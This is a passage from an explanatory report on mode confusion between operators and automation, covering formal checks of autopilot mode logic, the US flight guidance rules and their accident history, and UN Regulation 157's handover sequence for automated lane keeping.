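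This method finds the least a display must show to work in principle, but it does not address how to make people look at the display and understand it in time. In the same example, the simulated aircraft had one window for the pitch mode and another for the armed capture, so its display already distinguished all four conditions. The display contained everything a pilot needed to predict the autopilot, but the captain was still surprised.

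Later researchers extended the approach to models that include a machine's continuous motion as well as its modes. According to Byrnes and Sturton, Oishi and colleagues used such a model in 2002 to apply the approach to the display for an aircraft's automatic landing. This brings researchers closer to detecting the inconsistency that Butler and colleagues could not, but such models are harder to search.

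### What a clean result covers

Every method that includes an operator needs a source for the operator's mental model. Rushby suggests training materials or the advice of human factors specialists. But training materials can be incomplete. Aviation Today reports that those for MD-11 pilots documented fewer than half of the rules that researchers had found. A model based on such materials would represent a pilot who had learned everything in them and nothing else. Rushby replies that the aim is to find designs that invite errors, so it is enough to test them against expectations that a reasonable pilot might have. This works well if analysts try several plausible models, because with only one they may miss a surprise that a different pilot would have.

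Mode logic is often small enough to search by computer. Even with its supervisory and control modes included, the Tessellator has only about 4.3 million combinations of state, and Rushby describes searches of tens of millions of states as routine in the design of computer hardware and communication protocols. A model that includes positions, speeds or routes has too many states to search, but an engineer can often replace these with simpler facts. The Tessellator's transition table, for instance, needs to include only whether the planner has sent a new route, not the route itself. A model simplified in this way can't reveal a route that leads to the wrong place, as the one at Cali did.

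Simplification can also produce false alarms. Rushby's model allows the aircraft to reach the selected altitude and then come near it, which is not always physically possible. He accepts this because a model that allows more behavior than the real machine still includes every sequence the machine can follow. An analyst who gets an impossible counterexample can add detail to the model and search again.

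None of these studies models a planner with its own record of the world. In the flight guidance systems, the flight management system only supplies events. Rushby proposed extending his method to several people with different mental models, such as a pilot and an air traffic controller, and a planner could be added in the same way. For the Tessellator, an engineer might add one variable for who the operator thinks is in command and another for the planner's record, and require both to match the supervisory mode. If the operator's belief changes only when she selects a mode, the search would soon find a mismatch in the case of the released dead-man switch, where she has command after the robot recovers but still thinks the planner does.

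A search that finds no errors also covers only the properties that someone thought to check. Butler and colleagues identified more than 50 properties of their flight guidance system, but conceded that they could not guarantee the list was complete or correctly stated. Trying to prove some properties did help them discover others that earlier specifications had not mentioned.

The usual defence of these methods is that they aim to find faults, not to prove that none exist. Rushby calls this refutation, as opposed to verification. The defence is good when the search finds something, because a counterexample is a short list of events that an engineer can try on the real machine or in a simulator. If the surprise occurs there, it no longer matters how crude the model was. Rushby also argues that a complete search of a simplified model generally finds more problems than a partial test of the real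 system, but his evidence comes from hardware and protocols, which don't involve human operators.

The defence does not cover searches that find nothing. Rushby concludes from his final searches that the repaired design "does not harbor surprises" for a forgetful pilot who follows the light. Claiming that faults are absent is risky, as the example of the aircraft that may leave altitude hold by itself shows. A more cautious conclusion is that one kind of surprise cannot occur in this model, for a pilot who knows when the capture button has no effect.

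This work does not directly support the stronger claim that checked designs lead to fewer errors in use. Rushby reconstructed a past event, the flight guidance studies examined a representative example, and Byrnes and Sturton examined a written standard. None of them had operators use a design before and after repair. Byrnes and Sturton mention one study that came closer, in which Horiguchi and colleagues (2006) estimated how likely a cruise control display was to cause mode confusion and evaluated the estimate with users. Such a test can show whether predictions match what people do, but not whether a repaired design helps them. Testing that for the kill-the-capture surprise would require giving a clearance to 5,000 feet to one group of crews using the original autopilot and another group using the repaired one.

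## Rules on how control may pass between person and machine

The cruise control standard that Byrnes and Sturton searched for ambiguities was voluntary. Other specifications are legally binding, and a manufacturer has to show that an airliner or an automated car meets them before selling it. Engineers can read these rules the way they would read the Tessellator's transition table, to find the conditions under which control may pass between person and machine.

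The US rules for airliners mostly specify a required result and leave the design to the manufacturer. The United Nations rule for cars that keep their lane automatically sets out a sequence of steps, some with time limits in seconds.

### What an autopilot must do

The main US rule covers flight guidance systems, which include the autopilot, the autothrottle and the flight director. Its current text is in the eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. It has requirements for each stage of a handover:

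- **Engagement.** Switching on the system or changing its mode must not disturb the flight path by more than a "minor transient", one that would not significantly reduce safety margins.
- **Mode indication.** The aircraft must show the current mode, including armed modes and changes the system makes by itself. The position of a selector switch does not count as an indication.
- **Disengagement.** When the autopilot disengages, each pilot must get a warning that is both visible and audible and distinct from all others in the cockpit. Loss of the autothrottle requires only a caution, a lower level of alert.
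- **Override.** If a pilot pushes against the autopilot without disengaging it, the autopilot must not create a potential hazard. The same applies when a pilot moves the thrust levers against the autothrottle.

The section also has a general requirement to "minimize flightcrew errors and confusion" about what the system is doing.

A similar limit on transients for ships and drones would cover transfers like the one that moved the rudder on the *McCain* and the one that shut off the fuel on the Predator.

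A second, broader rule, the eCFR's *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, covers everything the crew operates from their seats. The equipment must behave in a "predictable and unambiguous" way and let the crew intervene. Where practicable, it must also help them manage errors that a manufacturer can reasonably expect. This last requirement excludes errors from poor manual flying, recklessness and malice, but clearly includes ordinary mode errors.

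"Predictable" resembles the properties that Byrnes and Sturton checked by computer, so a manufacturer could use their method to look for violations. But the rule assumes a qualified crew trained on the equipment, so a manufacturer could argue that a confusing mode is predictable to anyone who remembers the training. Yet many of the pilots Mauro and colleagues tested could not explain what their automation had done.

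### The accidents behind the aircraft rule

The FAA explained its reasons for the flight guidance rule in *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (Federal Register, 2006). The old rules covered the autopilot and the flight director's switch, but not the autothrottle. The FAA wrote the new rule in response to a series of accidents and incidents in which crews had difficulty with automation, three of which it named.

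In the 1994 crash at Nagoya, the crew and the autopilot worked against each other. In November 1995, an American Airlines MD-80 descended too low, clipped trees and landed short of the runway. In July 1996, the captain of an American Airlines MD-11 told the first officer to slow a descent that the autopilot was flying, and the aircraft pitched up violently, injuring four people. The NTSB then recommended that new autopilots be designed to prevent such upsets when a pilot moves the controls.

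The FAA's account of Nagoya seems mistaken in attributing NTSB recommendation A-92-035 to the accident. The number suggests that the NTSB issued the recommendation in 1992, two years before the accident. It also concerns autopilot failures that tilt the aircraft too slowly for the crew to notice, which is not what happened at Nagoya. The MD-11 recommendation is much closer to the rule on override.

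### From a goal to 25 pounds

The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) describes one acceptable way to comply with the requirement to "minimize confusion", and manufacturers may propose others. The FAA has since amended this guidance twice, and it remains active.

The guidance addresses the two opposite override rules that contributed to the accidents at Nagoya and in the Everglades. An autopilot should disengage when a pilot pushes hard enough to show that he means to overpower it, but not when someone bumps the column while getting into a seat. On some aircraft, 25 pounds of force has proved a suitable threshold outside the approach, more than it took to release altitude hold on the Eastern TriStar.

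For approaches, landings and go-arounds, the FAA has accepted higher thresholds on some aircraft so that pilots don't disengage the autopilot by accident. The Nagoya crew were in this phase of flight, so a threshold alone might not have saved them. The guidance therefore also says that a long push below the threshold must not create a hazard, for example by causing the autopilot to trim against the pilot and leave the aircraft badly out of balance when it disengages.

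The guidance recommends displaying active and armed modes in different places and colours. It singles out altitude capture as a mode the display should announce, because a pilot's actions can have different effects during the short time it is active, as in the kill-the-capture scenario. It also warns that using one knob to set several kinds of target has led pilots to select wrong values, as may have happened at Strasbourg.

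A weaker recommendation in the guidance is to draw attention to a newly active mode with a box or flashing for a short period, "for example, ten seconds". The A320 at Strasbourg already had a ten-second box. The FAA acknowledges that a mode display may not be enough when the crew are busy, and tells manufacturers to consider what would happen if the crew missed the change. If the consequences would be serious, the aircraft should give a proper alert.

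### The handover sequence for automated lane keeping

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies to cars that can steer and control their speed for long periods without input from the driver. While the system is driving, the driver may do something else but must be able to take over. The first version, in force from 2021, allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the current series of amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h. A United Nations (2020) treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom but not the United States.

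The rules on control amount to a small state machine with four main states:

| From | To | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Active | The driver deliberately switches the system on, and all the preconditions hold |
| Active | Off | The driver uses the off control while in control of the steering, steers firmly enough, or brakes or accelerates while holding the wheel |
| Active | Transition demand | A precondition no longer holds, the system meets an event or failure it must hand over, or the driver brakes or accelerates without holding the wheel, or uses the indicator |
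| Transition demand | Off | The driver does any of the things that switch off an active system, or takes hold of the wheel and is attentive |
| Transition demand | Minimum risk manoeuvre | The driver has not taken over, and at least 10 seconds have passed |
| Active or transition demand | Minimum risk manoeuvre | A severe failure occurs; the manoeuvre may start at once |
| Minimum risk manoeuvre | Off | The driver takes over, or the car has stopped |

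The preconditions require the driver to be in the seat, belted and available to take over. The system must have passed its self-check and have no relevant fault, and its data recorder must be working. The weather and surroundings must be suitable. The road must be closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

A transition demand is the signal for the driver to take over. It starts with a visual signal and a sound or vibration, and any film or game on the car's own screen stops. Within 4 seconds the demand must become more insistent and, if the car is moving, include a vibration or another signal the driver can feel. The car keeps driving itself during the demand. If the driver does not respond, it carries out a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally means slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. Afterwards the car must not move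 without manual input, and the driver cannot reactivate the system until the engine is restarted.

Some handovers are foreseeable, for example when the car is approaching its motorway exit. The demand must then come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver does nothing. Suppose the car holds its speed $v$ for the whole waiting time $t$ and then brakes at a rate $a$. It travels

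$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A car travelling at 130 km/h (36.1 metres per second) that waits 10 seconds and then brakes at the usual maximum of 4 m/s² covers 361 + 163 = 524 metres before it stops. At 60 km/h it covers about 201 metres. A car that slows down during the demand needs less distance.

The driver cannot be relied on to react to a sudden obstacle. At 130 km/h the sensors must have a range of at least 150 metres, a distance the car covers in about four seconds. The regulation therefore requires the system to stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle. The Uber test car in Tempe depended on its operator for emergency braking, which this rule would not allow.

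### Testing the sequence for gaps

The ten seconds are a minimum, and the same paragraph sets no maximum. For a planned event, the need to stop in time limits how long the car can wait. After an unexpected event, such as heavy rain, a designer could let the demand run longer. The paragraph also gives no reason for the ten seconds, so an engineer who wanted to change the number would not know what it was meant to allow for. An intent specification would have recorded the reason beside the rule.

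The rules also allow a delay when a driver falls asleep. The system must treat a driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking or head movement, have shown within the last 30 seconds that he is available. Once it judges him unavailable, it warns him, and if he does not react, it must issue the transition demand within 15 seconds. In the slowest case, the demand comes 45 seconds after his last sign of attention, and the car starts to stop at least 10 seconds after that. This delay is tolerable only because the system can drive safely in the meantime.

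The rules on override address the problem in the Tesla crashes where a driver had accidentally cancelled only the steering. Under Regulation 157, switching off automated lane keeping must not activate another function that keeps steering or controlling the speed, so the driver gets the whole task back at once. A sound also signals the change, unless the driver is responding to a demand to take over that already included one. Without the sound, the only required sign that the system is off is that the "active" symbol or the instruction to take over disappears, which is easy to miss.

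During a transition demand, grabbing the wheel switches the system off only if the driver is also looking at the road or the mirrors, or has their head turned towards the driving task. If the driver is still looking at a phone, the system stays on. This protects against a driver taking control before they know what is happening. But it also means that the same grip can have two results, depending on the car's assessment of the driver's attention, which the driver may not know about.

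The regulation is not entirely consistent about who has the final say. Its introduction states that the driver can override the system at any time, but a later paragraph allows the system to weaken or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. The later rule is sensible, but a driver who had read only the introduction would wrongly believe that they could always override the system.

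GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists four supplements that followed between 2023 and 2025. Its summaries mention no change to the 4-second or 10-second limits.

### Driver assistance and driverless cars

A separate rule, the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), has applied since September 2024 to driver control assistance systems, which help to control the car while the driver remains responsible for driving. Such a car may feel much like one with automated lane keeping, since both steer themselves along a motorway. But a driver using automated lane keeping may watch a film on the car's screen, while a driver using assistance has to watch the road. In a car that offered both, mistaking assistance for automated driving could be fatal, which is a good reason for Regulation 157's ban on slipping from automated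 driving into assistance.

The Council of the EU listed both regulations among those that the UN's vehicle forum might amend in June 2026. At its meeting that month, the forum adopted a regulation for fully automated driving that takes a different approach. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must run a safety management system and make a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

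The two approaches may soon overlap. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a proposal to exempt automated lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they are already approved under the new regulation. If the forum adopts this, a manufacturer could either follow the fixed sequence or argue that its own design is safe.

### Exact limits or broad goals?

The aircraft and car rules differ most in what happens when the automation gives up control:

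| Question | US flight guidance rule | UN Regulation 157 |
|---|---|---|
| How must the machine show its mode? | Active and armed modes and all changes, in a layout the manufacturer chooses | A dedicated symbol and a signal visible at the edge of the driver's vision |
| When must it announce that it is giving up control? | After disengagement, with a warning | Before, with a demand that normally lasts at least 10 seconds if nobody responds |
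| What if nobody takes over? | No fixed procedure | It stops the car |
| When does a person's push take effect? | The manufacturer decides, provided there is no hazard | Above a "reasonable threshold" of force and duration |

The best argument for exact limits is that anyone can check them. A test laboratory with a stopwatch can fail a car that starts its minimum risk manoeuvre after eight seconds when there has been no severe failure. Nobody can measure whether a manufacturer has minimized confusion, because nobody knows how little confusion is achievable. A fixed sequence also helps drivers who change cars, because they do not have to learn a new handover each time.

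Exact rules suit only the machines their drafters had in mind. Regulation 157 ends its handover sequence by stopping the car, but an airliner can't stop in flight. It also assumes that someone is in the driver's seat. Exact limits can also discourage better designs, since a manufacturer that has met a ten-second rule has less reason to ask whether ten seconds is enough. A broad goal lets designers solve the problem in other ways, such as removing a confusing mode instead of announcing it.

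Goals leave more to the judgement of individual officials, and regulators disagree about how precisely to define them. When the FAA proposed its flight guidance rule, Canada's aviation authority objected to a definition of "significant transient" that mentioned non-fatal injuries. It thought people would interpret the term very differently, and preferred to let certification specialists decide which disturbances were acceptable. The FAA kept the definition because it matched the language manufacturers already used to classify failures.

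The car and aircraft rules differ less than they first appear to. Regulation 157 lets the manufacturer choose how hard a driver must steer to override the system, although that threshold largely determines how often drivers will override it by accident. The guidance for the aircraft rule, by contrast, gives an example of 25 pounds. For most of these questions, the better model seems to be the aircraft one, in which the law states the goal, the guidance gives a number, and a manufacturer that wants to use a different number must show that it works. A fixed sequence is probably better for the order and timing of a handover to an ordinary driver, where uniformity is valuable in itself.

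Both rules cover planners in less detail. The Federal Register notice excludes flight planning from the definition of a flight guidance system, so a compliant aircraft could still follow a bad route, like the one flown at Cali. The broader rule on crew equipment covers the flight management system, but only through general requirements such as predictability. Regulation 157 requires a car to signal that it is changing lanes. Neither Regulation 157 nor the flight guidance rule has a condition, like the one in the Tessellator's table, that prevents a machine from resuming an outdated plan.

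### Have the rules prevented accidents?

The FAA calculated that its flight guidance rule would be worth its cost if it prevented seven accidents in 34 years, or about one every five years. This is a break-even point, not a prediction of what the rule would achieve. The FAA conceded in its Federal Register notice that the changes might not have prevented the earlier accidents.

Measuring the rule's effect would be difficult because it applies only to new designs and some changes to existing ones. The Turkish Airlines and Asiana crashes of 2009 and 2013 came after the rule took effect, but they are poor evidence that it failed because both aircraft types had entered service in the 1990s. The Asiana crash does show how a compliant display might not be enough, since the aircraft displayed "HOLD" and nobody noticed. The requirement that the system keep the aircraft out of unsafe speeds would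 have helped that crew more than another mode label. A fall in accidents among newer aircraft would also be hard to attribute to the rule, because training and ground proximity warnings have improved too.

Cars under Regulation 157 could provide better evidence. Their recorders must store every activation, transition demand and minimum risk manoeuvre, along with how the driver switched the system off and whether the car suppressed an input. Researchers with access to these records could count how often drivers fail to respond within ten seconds, and how often they switch the system off and back on within moments, which might indicate an accidental override. The researchers would still have to ask drivers which mode they thought the car was in.
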